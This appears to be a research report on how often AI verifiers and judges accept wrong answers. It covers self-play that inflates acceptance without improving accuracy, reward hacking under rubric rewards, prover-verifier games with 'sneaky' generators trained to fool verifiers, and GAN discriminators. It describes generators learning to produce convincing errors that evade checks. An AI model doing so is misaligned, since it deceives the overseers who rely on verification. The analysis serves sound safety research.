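
If the FPR depends on the generator's mistakes, it should differ between generators. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge each other's solutions to problems with known answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When Qwen2.5-72B verified mathematics solutions, its FPR was 0.32 on those by Llama-3.1-8B and 0.83 on those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. These figures are 1 minus the reported true negative rates of 0.68 and 0.17.

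The comparison covers only problems on which every generator produced at least one wrong solution, so the stronger model's errors do not come from a harder set of problems. Nearly all the verifiers followed the pattern in all three subject areas. The TPR was mostly above 0.7 and rose slightly as generators improved, but even with a TPR of 1, J would be only 0.17 for Qwen3-32B's solutions.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistakes generators make. Weak generators contradict themselves or make other surface errors, which a verifier can spot without solving the problem. A strong generator may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. When the researchers had a separate language model look for surface errors, it found fewer in the work of stronger generators. Using a better verifier also helped less when the generator was strong,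 with both GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B raising the share of correct answers by at most about ten points.

These are different models, not one model at different stages of training, and none of them had been trained using the verifier's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi therefore treat this kind of drift during reinforcement learning as a hypothesis for most verifiers, but they cite a step-level verifier that lost accuracy as training went on.

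### Training a generator on its own verdicts

To observe the drift directly, an experimenter has to follow one generator through training and keep checking the verifier's verdicts against ground truth. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) did this with Qwen3 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

Each run of the main experiment has two iterations. In each iteration, Qwen3-4B writes four answers to each of 128 training questions, then acts as the judge, scoring every answer without a reference and accepting those that score at least 0.5. The algorithm pairs an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question, and direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. A hidden anchor compares final answers with the answer key. Neither the judge nor the training algorithm has access to the result, so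 a rise in acceptance without a matching rise in anchor accuracy must come from the judge's errors. Nothing rewards the judge for accuracy, so this is a one-sided version of adversarial self-play. Retraining the judge on the new errors might have changed the outcome.

The table gives the results on 1,319 test questions.

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
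| Accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| FPR | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| J | 0.313 | 0.059 |

After training, 20% of answers were correct and the judge accepted 94%. Both figures are averages over three runs, but the FPR and J come from the mildest run, so the acceptance equation gives about 0.92 for the second column instead of 0.938. For the first column, it gives the measured 0.716.

The generator's wrong answers became more convincing during training. Zhou tested this by having the original, untrained judge score answers to a subset of 128 questions, because the judge and generator are the same model and training might have made the judge more lenient. The untrained judge's FPR still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, although the number of wrong answers hardly changed. With Qwen3-8B, the FPR started lower, at 0.44, but ended higher, at 0.93. The accepted wrong answers were shorter than before and neatly laid out,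 with errors in the arithmetic, so the judge was not simply favouring long answers.

A control run kept the data and algorithm the same but used the answer key as the reward. The gap between acceptance and accuracy changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about three points. The judge's verdicts, not DPO, therefore caused the inflation. In longer runs of five iterations, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy flat.

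### How large the gap can become

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a ceiling, which follows from the acceptance equation:

gap = c × TPR + (1 − c) × FPR − c
= (1 − c) × FPR − c × FNR.

The FPR cannot exceed 1 and the last term only subtracts, so the gap is at most 1 − c. A verifier can overstate accuracy only by accepting errors, so the overstatement must be small when the generator makes few errors.

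In this form, the bound must hold because no acceptance rate can exceed 1, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. It is falsifiable if c is the accuracy before training, because training might lower accuracy and push the gap past the bound. Experiments are also needed to show how close the gap comes to the bound.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Limit on the gap | Gap after | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
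| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 0.906 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 0.930 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K variant, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 0.540 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

In the top two rows, the gap reached more than 90% of the limit. In the third row, the gap was small even though the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers, because only about one answer in six was wrong. A small gap is therefore no evidence of a good verifier. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct.

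Zhou also proposes a warning score, computed before training as the initial FPR times (1 − c). The score separates low-accuracy settings from high-accuracy ones. But among four sizes of Qwen3, the 8B model had the lowest score, about 0.30, and the second-largest gap, so an initially strict judge offered little protection.

### Judges that took no part in training

*No Free Checker* recommends rescoring the outputs with a panel of verifiers that the generator was not trained against. This check depends on the generator having learned only the quirks of one verifier. Zhou rescored the trained Qwen3-4B's answers with several such unseen verifiers.

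| Judge | FPR before → after | J before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 0.651 → 0.906 | 0.313 → 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 → 0.568 | 0.270 → 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 → 0.918 | 0.207 → 0.051 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 → 0.766 | 0.377 → 0.165 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 0.438 → 0.552 | 0.311 → 0.086 |

The FPR rose for every judge. Llama's rose least, but its J fell almost as far as the others' because it also began to reject more correct answers. Its TPR, inferred from the two figures in its row, dropped from 0.75 to 0.65. Because Llama accepted far fewer of the wrong answers than the generator's own judge did, a panel of unseen judges would still have given some warning here, but it would not have shown how severe the problem was.

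The three-family ensemble in the bottom row accepts an answer only if all three judges do. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run, barely fewer than Llama alone (56.8%), and 65% on average over three runs. If the judges had erred independently, it would have accepted 47% in this run (0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918).

Zhou explains the failure with a model in which every judge becomes more likely to accept a wrong answer as the answer becomes more plausible. The judges' combined verdict then has the same weakness under any rule in which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection, including majority and unanimity rules. The model is a simplification, but it fits the observed correlations between the judges and Iyengar's finding that a third of the wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight language-model judges.

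Using the three-judge ensemble as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not change. The false positive rate of a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward also rose, from 0.56 to 0.85. Training against three judges at once apparently led the generator to make errors that convince judges in general.

### Making the judge answer first

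Zhou then told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring and to reject when unsure, but its FPR on the 128-question subset was still 0.719 after self-play. The FPR fell to 0.012 when the judge instead had to write down its own answer before comparing, and accepted only if the two answers matched. The judge could see the candidate answer in both cases. Requiring a written answer first and a match also lowered the FPR of a Llama-3.1-8B judge, to 0.035.

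The reason is that the judge can now accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. If it works independently of the candidate, its FPR therefore cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems without seeing the candidate, which puts the limit at 0.07. An FPR of 0.719 is about ten times that, so the judge that was told to solve the problem cannot have been working independently. Zhou concludes that seeing a finished answer drew it towards agreement. The change in the order of work may not explain all of the improvement, however, because the new procedure also replaces the judge's discretion with a mechanical comparison.

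The method also works as a reward. In another set of runs, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate, and its answer served as the answer key. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. This reward prevented the inflation, but the generator's accuracy at mathematics stayed roughly flat.

All this depends on a judge that can solve the problems. In these experiments the judge solved 93% of them, while the generator solved 20% because it had to answer without reasoning. The judges were less capable on programming problems. There, making an 8B judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23, but for a 1.7B judge the gap grew slightly, from 0.59 to 0.64. The method also needs answers that a program can compare, which excludes essays, advice and most other open-ended work.

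### Where the effect was small

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low in the main experiment by disabling the model's reasoning mode and asking for a short structured answer, so that the model would make many errors on a task with a reliable answer key. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models solved 76% to 88% of the problems before training, and the gap after training was only 0.09 to 0.13. The 0.74 gap therefore doesn't estimate what happens when a capable model trains on easy problems. It is more relevant to problems at the edge of a model's ability, but Zhou did not run self-play on a task that was hard without these restrictions.

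The nearest substitute is a selection experiment in which Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and judged them itself. Although the model reasoned freely, it passed the unit tests only 27% of the time. As the number of programs to choose from grew from one to 16, the gap between how often the judge accepted the chosen program and how often that program passed the tests rose from 0.20 to 0.59. With 16 programs, the judge nearly always found one to accept, as the sampling formula predicts, but the share of chosen programs that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

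Even with reasoning suppressed, the outcome varied between runs. When Gemma-3-12B was both generator and judge, its false positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82 in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed flat in all five. A single run without a rise in the false positive rate is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe to train against.

### Rubrics and verifiers of different quality

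Medical advice and scientific explanations have no single final answer to check, so developers often score them with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. A language model decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with rubric rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science prompts. Some runs used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and both stayed fixed during training.

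The researchers used a panel of three frontier models from different companies in place of ground truth. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the verifier newly credited and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three models rejected.

| Verifier | Wrong share of new credits, medical | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
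| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These figures are closer to 1 minus precision than to an FPR. They could rise because the verifier accepts more failures, or because the generator runs out of real improvements and only the wrong credits remain. Either way, the reward had stopped tracking quality. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong verifier kept its gains. In the medical setting, wrong credits rose by about 25 points for larger generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters, much as they did for the 7B model.

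The verifiers made ordinary mistakes. They credited a two-part criterion when the response met only one part, inferred a claim the response never made, or accepted a related topic in place of the specific point. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Much as in the two-kinds example, the generator seems to have made more use of weaknesses that were there from the start rather than finding new ones.

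Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that can be computed without the panel. At each checkpoint they showed the generator the rubric, sampled responses, and measured the probability the generator assigned to those responses without the rubric. In every run this probability peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising until the end or close to it. The measure works only if the generator writes good responses when it can read the rubric, which the researchers had to confirm with the panel. The result is therefore consistent with the proof by Moya, Thornley and Lin that a training record cannot reveal accepted errors.

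The panel consists of language models that could miss the same errors as the verifiers, although it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as experts agree with each other on similar tasks. Each configuration also had only one training run.

A verifier can apply the rubric well and still reward worse responses. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without a rubric. The trained model's responses were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% was for criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. An FPR measured against such a rubric would not count these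 faults, because the rubric does not penalise them.

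## What the adversarial game teaches the verifier

Adversarial self-play should teach a verifier to reject the kinds of wrong output it used to accept. When the generator finds one, that output becomes training data for the verifier. None of the verifiers in the previous section learned this way.

The main advantage of adversarial training is better data. A random sample of outputs may contain few of the mistakes that fool the verifier, whereas a generator trained to get its outputs accepted produces more and more of them. These mistakes would undermine a fixed verifier, but a verifier that keeps training can learn from them. Once it rejects every incorrect output the generator can find, producing correct outputs should be the easiest way left to gain acceptance.

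This argument requires a source of correct labels for the new outputs. It also requires the verifier to learn what makes an output wrong, which is harder than learning to recognize patterns typical of this generator.

### Completeness and soundness

The theory comes from interactive proofs, a topic in computational complexity where a weak but trusted verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it of a true claim, and sound if no prover can convince it of a false one. Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used this idea to train two neural networks in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The prover, which this report calls the generator, sees a yes-or-no question and sends a message supporting "yes", whatever the right answer is. The verifier sees the message and all or part of the question, and is rewarded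 for answering correctly.

A "yes" to a question whose answer is "no" is a false positive. Completeness therefore means the FNR is zero with a suitable generator, and soundness means the FPR is zero with every generator. Because soundness covers every generator, optimising the generator further cannot undo it, and measuring an FPR of zero against one generator does not establish it.

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) allow for verifier mistakes by giving a proof system a completeness error and a soundness error. They call the system valid if the two add up to less than 1. Since J is 1 − FNR − FPR, this is the earlier condition that J must be positive, but applied to the worst question and the most deceptive generator instead of averages.

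### Which games have good equilibria

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own. In the equilibrium that GANs aim for, the discriminator can only guess. Anil and colleagues found that whether an equilibrium guarantees a complete and sound verifier depends on the order of play. Each player's strategy is its network's weights. The players can choose their weights at the same time, or either can go first, and the question can appear before, between or after their choices, which gives eight games.

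| Order of play | Result |
|---|---|
| The verifier chooses first, before the question appears (two games) | The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound pairs |
| Both choose at once, then the question appears | Complete and sound pairs are equilibria, but so are some useless pairs ("coordination problem") |
| The generator chooses, then the verifier, then the question appears | An equilibrium can be useless ("flood-the-zone") |
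| The verifier sees the question before it chooses (four games) | An equilibrium can be useless ("trivial verifier") |

The simplest failure is the trivial verifier. If training can set the verifier's weights after the question is fixed, it can set them to always output the right answer to that question, whatever the message contains. The verifier then learns nothing about checking messages.

A generator can minimize its loss by sending the verifier no information. Suppose that the answer is "yes" or "no" with equal probability, and that the generator can send either the true answer or a meaningless symbol. Its loss is −log₂ of the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". If the generator commits to sending true answers, the verifier learns to give "yes" a probability of 0 whenever the answer is "no", which makes the generator's loss infinite. If the generator commits to the meaningless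 symbol, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 1/2, so the generator's loss is 1 on every question.

The coordination problem arises when the verifier ignores all messages and the generator sends noise. The pair is then stuck, because the verifier gains nothing by reading noise and the generator gains nothing by sending proofs that the verifier ignores.

When the verifier chooses first, its loss depends on the generator's best reply. If any wrong message could fool the verifier, the generator would send it and the verifier's loss would rise. A complete and sound verifier has zero loss, so it is the best choice if the network can represent one. The theorem assumes that the network can, which may be doubtful when the verifier is small and the task is hard.

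Ordinary training does not follow any of these orders exactly. Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in alternation and analysed where gradient descent leads in a small version of the game. If each generator update treated the current verifier as fixed, training reached the good equilibrium. If each update also accounted for the verifier's response, the generator ended up sending only meaningless symbols. Standard reinforcement learning resembles the first case because it treats the current reward as fixed. Most real training stops near an equilibrium without reaching it, and Anil and colleagues leave open how the players behave there.

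Hammond and Adam-Day raise a more basic objection, which is that the theorem for the verifier-first game requires a verifier that makes no errors. They show that once the verifier can randomise and make some errors, an equilibrium may be invalid and a valid system may not be an equilibrium. This can happen because the verifier minimises its average loss. If one kind of question is very common, it may do so by becoming lenient enough to get that kind right, even if the generator can then fool it on the rest. They restore the guarantee by having both players optimise for the worst case. But a finite set of labelled examples does not show the worst case, and their experiments used simpler training methods than the theory calls for.

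In one of those experiments, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a program was correct or contained a subtle bug, with GPT-4o as the generator. After eight rounds of fine-tuning, a verifier that could question the generator over several turns was around 11% more accurate than one that had trained alone. The verifier that trained alone also drifted towards rejecting programs. Each round kept only the transcripts in which the verdict was right, so a verifier that rarely accepted programs at first was trained on few examples of correct acceptance. Replacing some of its verdicts with the true labels during training greatly reduced the drift.

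### The frozen-verifier test

High accuracy during training does not show that the verifier has learned to check anything. Anil and colleagues warn that it may have learned the generator's "tell", an irrelevant feature of the messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. Such a verifier would look accurate as long as that correlation held, but might accept wrong answers from a generator whose messages lacked it.

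The test freezes the verifier and gives its opponent more resources. In one version, the generator keeps training against the frozen verifier. In the other, an optimiser starts with the generator's message and adjusts it to raise the verifier's acceptance score as far as possible. In both versions, the messages change but the verifier cannot adapt, so recognising patterns from the generator's earlier messages no longer helps.

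They applied the test to two toy tasks. In the first, the question is a single bit, and the generator sends one of 16 symbols, one of which is available only when the answer is "yes". In the second, called FindThePlus, each image is a 10 × 10 pixel grid with a small plus sign in one of two colours, and the verifier must decide whether the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only part of the image, so it relies on the generator's message to choose where to look. After training, the generator sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, which the verifier rejected.

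For comparison, the researchers also trained verifiers collaboratively, with a generator whose goal was always the right answer. After adversarial training, the frozen verifier's precision was 1.0 in three of the four combinations of task and attack, and 0.99 in the fourth, where the optimiser adjusted the messages in FindThePlus. After collaborative training, precision was 0 in all four. Recall (the TPR) was 1.0 throughout.

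These figures make sense as specificity (1 minus the FPR), the term used in the captions of the same tables. They cannot be precision, because a verifier that accepts every correct case cannot have a precision of 0. Read as specificity, they show that the collaboratively trained verifier accepted every wrong claim, an FPR of 1, because its training had included no misleading messages. After adversarial training, the worst FPR was about 0.01.

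The results show what adversarial training can achieve, but not how reliably. For FindThePlus, Anil and colleagues report the best of four runs, at the checkpoint where the verifier did best against optimised messages, and they note that the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. For the first task, they kept training until the frozen verifier passed. Choosing a checkpoint this way requires ground truth, and a verifier that passes may still accept wrong messages that the optimiser did not find.

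### Helpful and sneaky generators

Three years later, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried the game on language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. They mainly wanted to make solutions easier for people to check, but they also measured how hard the verifier was to fool.

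One language model, the generator, plays either a helpful or a sneaky role, depending on its prompt. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, but the solutions must be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. An answer key determines which solutions are correct, so the generator's reward never depends on the verifier alone.

In each round, the verifier first trains on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the original generator and the generators of all earlier rounds. The generator then trains against that verifier. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the collection of solutions carries over, including deceptions from earlier rounds.

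Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training separate sneaky generators against them, using three rewards. For two of the rewards, they counted an attack as successful when 95% of the generator's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful role's correct ones. For the third, which depended only on the verifier's score, they counted it as successful when the generator's accuracy fell below 20%. The table combines these tests with results from the main training. Size means the computing power used to pretrain the model.

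| Verifier's size relative to the generator | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak generators |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks still found exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round |
| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust from round to round |

The bottom row matters for self-play because one model often acts as both generator and verifier, as in Zhou's experiments. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a generator similar to its verifier can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the explanation.

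Counting steps measures how much effort an attack takes, not the verifier's false positive rate. A verifier that withstands 8,000 steps might fail after 80,000. The success criterion also compares average scores, so an attack counts as a failure if its wrong solutions score slightly below the correct ones on average, even though many of them might score high enough to be accepted.

The experiment also produced a version of the "tell". Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to guess which role had written a solution. By the end of the first round, it distinguished the roles almost perfectly, so a verifier could have judged many solutions by their style. In the last round, it did little better than chance.

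Another reward put being right or wrong, depending on the role, ahead of being convincing. Under this reward, the two styles stayed easy to tell apart throughout, and the sneaky role needed fewer steps to fool the verifier in round 3 than in round 1. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that solutions with such obvious differences teach the verifier little about correctness. If so, adding more deceptions to the training data would not make the verifier harder to deceive.

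The deceptions that still worked became less obvious. Early sneaky solutions contained several plain mistakes or irrelevant passages, while later ones were mostly sound with a small flaw. People working under a time limit also caught fewer of the later ones, although the pilot study that found this had design flaws. The errors a verifier still misses after improving this way may therefore be harder for a human auditor to find.

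### Training on the verifier's score alone

Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles. They call it "iterative Goodharting" after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. The generator's only reward was the verifier's score, as in a purely adversarial loop. In each round, the generator trained until its accuracy fell below 20%. The researchers then added equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions from the whole run to the next verifier's training data.

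The collapse generally came later as the rounds went on, so retraining made the verifiers harder to exploit. Verifiers between 3/1,000 and 1/100 of the generator's size gained the most robustness, while smaller ones and those of equal size gained less. At 1/1,000, robustness also declined at some point. When the researchers attacked two of these verifiers with sneaky generators trained on the other rewards, robustness had improved in some cases but not in others. A verifier that learns to resist one way of optimising against it may therefore not resist another.

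This is encouraging evidence for self-play, but the answer key was essential. Kirchner and colleagues used it to label the solutions that trained each verifier and to detect when the generator had collapsed. Without it, they would have seen the generator's score keep improving. Joint training without an answer key, which a later section covers, lacks both safeguards. The evidence also comes from one set of fairly easy problems, and the researchers say their attacks are far from complete. They established that verifiers of suitable size became harder to fool with the attacks they tried, when ground truth was available for training.

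### A ranking has no error rates

Kirchner and colleagues define approximate soundness as a low false positive rate on adversarial solutions, but their verifier does not accept or reject anything. It gives each solution a score and learns from pairs of solutions to the same problem, one correct and one wrong. The training loss is

loss = −log σ(score of the correct solution − score of the wrong one),

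where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. Only the difference matters. Adding 10 to the score of every solution to one problem would leave this loss unchanged.

A verifier can therefore rank solutions perfectly within each problem and still be poor at deciding which to accept. Suppose it gives the following scores.

| | Correct solution | Wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
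| Problem A | 3 | 1 |
| Problem B | 0 | −2 |

The correct solution scores higher in both comparisons. But if the verifier accepts every score above 0.5, it accepts both solutions to problem A and rejects both solutions to problem B, so the FPR and the FNR are both 0.5 and J is 0. A threshold of 2 gives an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 0.5, and a threshold of −1 gives an FPR of 0.5 and an FNR of 0. No threshold makes both rates zero. Kirchner and colleagues add a penalty that pulls scores towards zero, which limits how much scores shift between problems but does not set a threshold.

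A ranking may be enough for GRPO, which only compares solutions to the same problem, but not for deciding whether a single output is good enough to use. Kirchner and colleagues also found that their later verifiers were better at picking a correct solution from a group that was half correct and half wrong. This is another test of ranking, so it doesn't show what the verifier would do if every solution in the group were wrong. Measuring an FPR requires a fixed threshold, and the rate holds only for that threshold.

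### Guarantees since 2024

Later work has extended the theory but has not produced a guarantee for a trained language-model verifier. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) addresses a side effect of the game: generators trained to be easy to check solve fewer problems. Kim and Lee train one model to solve problems, then a second to rewrite its solutions in a form the verifier can check. The rewriting model also has a sneaky role, in which it argues for wrong answers. They prove that the equilibria of the verifier-first version are exactly those in which the rewriting keeps the original answer and the verifier is complete and sound with respect to it. Their proof assumes that the verifier can become a perfect classifier, so it doesn't cover verifiers that can't.

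Kim and Lee used small open models on grade-school mathematics. The rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, almost the same as the original solver's 57.0%, while a generator trained with a method similar to Kirchner's reached 22.3%. The sneaky role needed more steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, which agrees with Kirchner's result. But Kim and Lee show only two rounds and do not report a false positive rate or a false negative rate.

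*Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) comes closer to measuring the two rates. It trains a classifier with two partners, one that selects helpful features of an input and one that selects misleading ones. For each class, it defines a completeness error (how often the classifier misses the class despite the helpful selection) and a soundness error (how often the misleading selection makes it predict the class wrongly). Separate figures for each class can reveal a weakness that an average would hide. However, this soundness error covers only one trained adversary, and a stronger one might mislead the classifier more often.

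Hand-designed protocols have much stronger guarantees. Freivalds' check, for example, tests a claimed product of two matrices by multiplying both sides by a random vector. A wrong product passes one test at most half the time, however cleverly the prover chose it, so it passes 20 independent tests less than once in a million tries. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives protocols for six families of problems with soundness errors below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8 million. These bounds come from the verifier's random choices, which the prover cannot control.

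Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend this kind of guarantee to a fallible person questioning a language model. Their protocol accepts a claim only after enough checks have passed, and it limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim, even if the model adapts its answers to the questions. But the user must supply an upper limit on how often each check lets a false claim through. For Freivalds' check, that limit is mathematically proven. If another language model does the checking, someone must justify a limit that holds for every strategy the generator might use, and an average error rate on a test set is not enough. Repeating the check with the same model does not solve the problem, because it may make the same mistake each time.

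In simulations with two language models, Zhang and colleagues told one to defend wrong answers, and the other rejected most of them. This result covers only the defences tried. Sedoc and colleagues' *Trust but Verify: Prover-Verifier Deliberation for Selective LLM Prediction* (2026), a different work from the 2025 paper with nearly the same title, does not claim that its language-model verifier is formally sound. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult expert questions, the gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers collapsed, and the verdicts were close to chance.

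## What GAN discriminators showed

Researchers have studied generative adversarial networks (GANs) since 2014, several years longer than the language-model games in the previous section. The GAN game is simple enough for researchers to work out exactly what the best discriminator (the GAN's verifier) would do and compare trained discriminators with it.

### The ideal discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the game. The generator turns random noise into an image. The discriminator, D, sees either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. The discriminator trains to maximise

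average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated images,

while the generator trains to minimise it, and the two take turns.

The best discriminator for a fixed generator follows from looking at one image at a time. Let p_data(x) be the probability of image x among real images and p_g(x) its probability among generated ones. The image then contributes

p_data(x) × log D(x) + p_g(x) × log(1 − D(x))

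to the total. The contribution is largest where its derivative is zero, which means p_data(x) / D(x) = p_g(x) / (1 − D(x)). Solving for D(x) gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)).

The optimal discriminator gives a score of 0.75 to an image that is three times as common in the data as in the generator's output. When the generator matches the data exactly, every image gets a score of 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, if both networks can represent any function, this match is the generator's only optimum.

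### What J measures for a discriminator

Suppose the discriminator accepts an image as real when its score is above one half, which happens when p_data(x) is greater than p_g(x). Its TPR is then the share of real images it accepts, and its FPR is the share of generated images it accepts. Both rates concern an image's origin, so they differ from the rates for correctness used so far. Subtracting one from the other gives

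J = sum of p_data(x) − p_g(x) over all images where p_data(x) > p_g(x).

This sum is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No other rule achieves a higher J, because accepting an image that is more common in the generator's output than in the data would raise the FPR more than the TPR.

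J falls toward 0 as the generator's distribution approaches the data's. In a simple example, both distributions are normal with variance 1, and their means are a distance d apart. The ideal discriminator accepts every value on the data's side of the midpoint between the means, so J is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

| Gap between the means | TPR | FPR | J |
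|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 (the discriminator guesses) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Every row uses the best possible discriminator, yet FPR rises and J falls to zero across the rows. When adversarial training succeeds, the discriminator therefore does no better than chance at telling its own generator's outputs from real data.

A discriminator can also perform at chance because it is weak. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a small measured distance may mean that the generator is close to the data or that the discriminator is too weak to detect the difference. The discriminator's own results do not show which is true.

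### Near-perfect discriminators that teach nothing

Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, found that a better discriminator gave the generator worse guidance in practice, although the theory predicts the opposite. They trained a DCGAN, a standard GAN for images, for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, then froze the generator and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy went to 1, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations, even against the generator from the longest run, whose images looked remarkably good.

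Their explanation is geometric. An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and real images occupy only a thin sheet of that space. The generator's images also form a thin sheet, because the generator starts from far fewer random numbers than an image has pixel values. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any sizeable area, just as two curves on paper usually cross only at isolated points. The total variation distance between real and generated images is then 1, however close the sheets are, and a perfect discriminator exists.

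A perfect discriminator is useless for training a generator. The generator learns from the gradient, which measures how the discriminator's output would change if the image changed slightly. A perfect discriminator can output 0 for a generated image and for everything near it, which makes the gradient zero. When Arjovsky and Bottou measured the gradient under the original objective, it shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude over 4,000 iterations of discriminator training. Under a common alternative, in which the generator maximises log D, the gradients grew large and noisy, and the updates made the images worse. Arjovsky and Bottou propose adding noise to both real and generated images so that the two distributions overlap.

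Reinforcement learning does not use the discriminator's gradient, but the generator likewise gets no learning signal from a GRPO group in which the verifier rejects every output. A verifier can therefore have a J of 1 for telling real from generated outputs while the generator learns nothing.

The experiment also reverses the frozen-verifier test, since it freezes the generator and trains a new verifier. If the new verifier finds a difference that the old one missed, the old one's low J was a sign that it was weak. But the test doesn't measure how much the difference matters, because the new verifier may tell good generated images from real ones by details nobody would notice.

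### Discriminators that miss a lack of variety

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) prove that a discriminator of limited size may fail to detect that a generator produces only a few thousand excellent photographs and is therefore a poor copy of the world. They define the "neural net distance", which in its simplest form is the largest gap between a network's average output on real images and on generated ones, across all networks of a given size. For a network that outputs only 0 or 1, this gap is J.

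Suppose a generator only repeats a fixed random sample of real images. If the distribution of real images is continuous, the total variation distance between it and the generator's output is 1, because any finite set of images has probability zero under that distribution. But if the sample contains somewhat more than p/ε² images, where p is the number of parameters in the discriminator, the neural net distance is at most ε, so no discriminator of that size can do much better than chance. Showing the discriminator more real images does not help, because the limit comes from its size.

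This result shows only that a generator could win with little variety. Arora and Zhang (2017) tested real generators in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, using a method based on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible dates. Duplicates become likely once the sample size approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. Arora and Zhang drew a batch of generated images, had a program pick the 20 most similar pairs, and looked for near-duplicates among them. If a batch of s images contains a duplicate at least half the time, the generator can probably produce only about s² distinct images.

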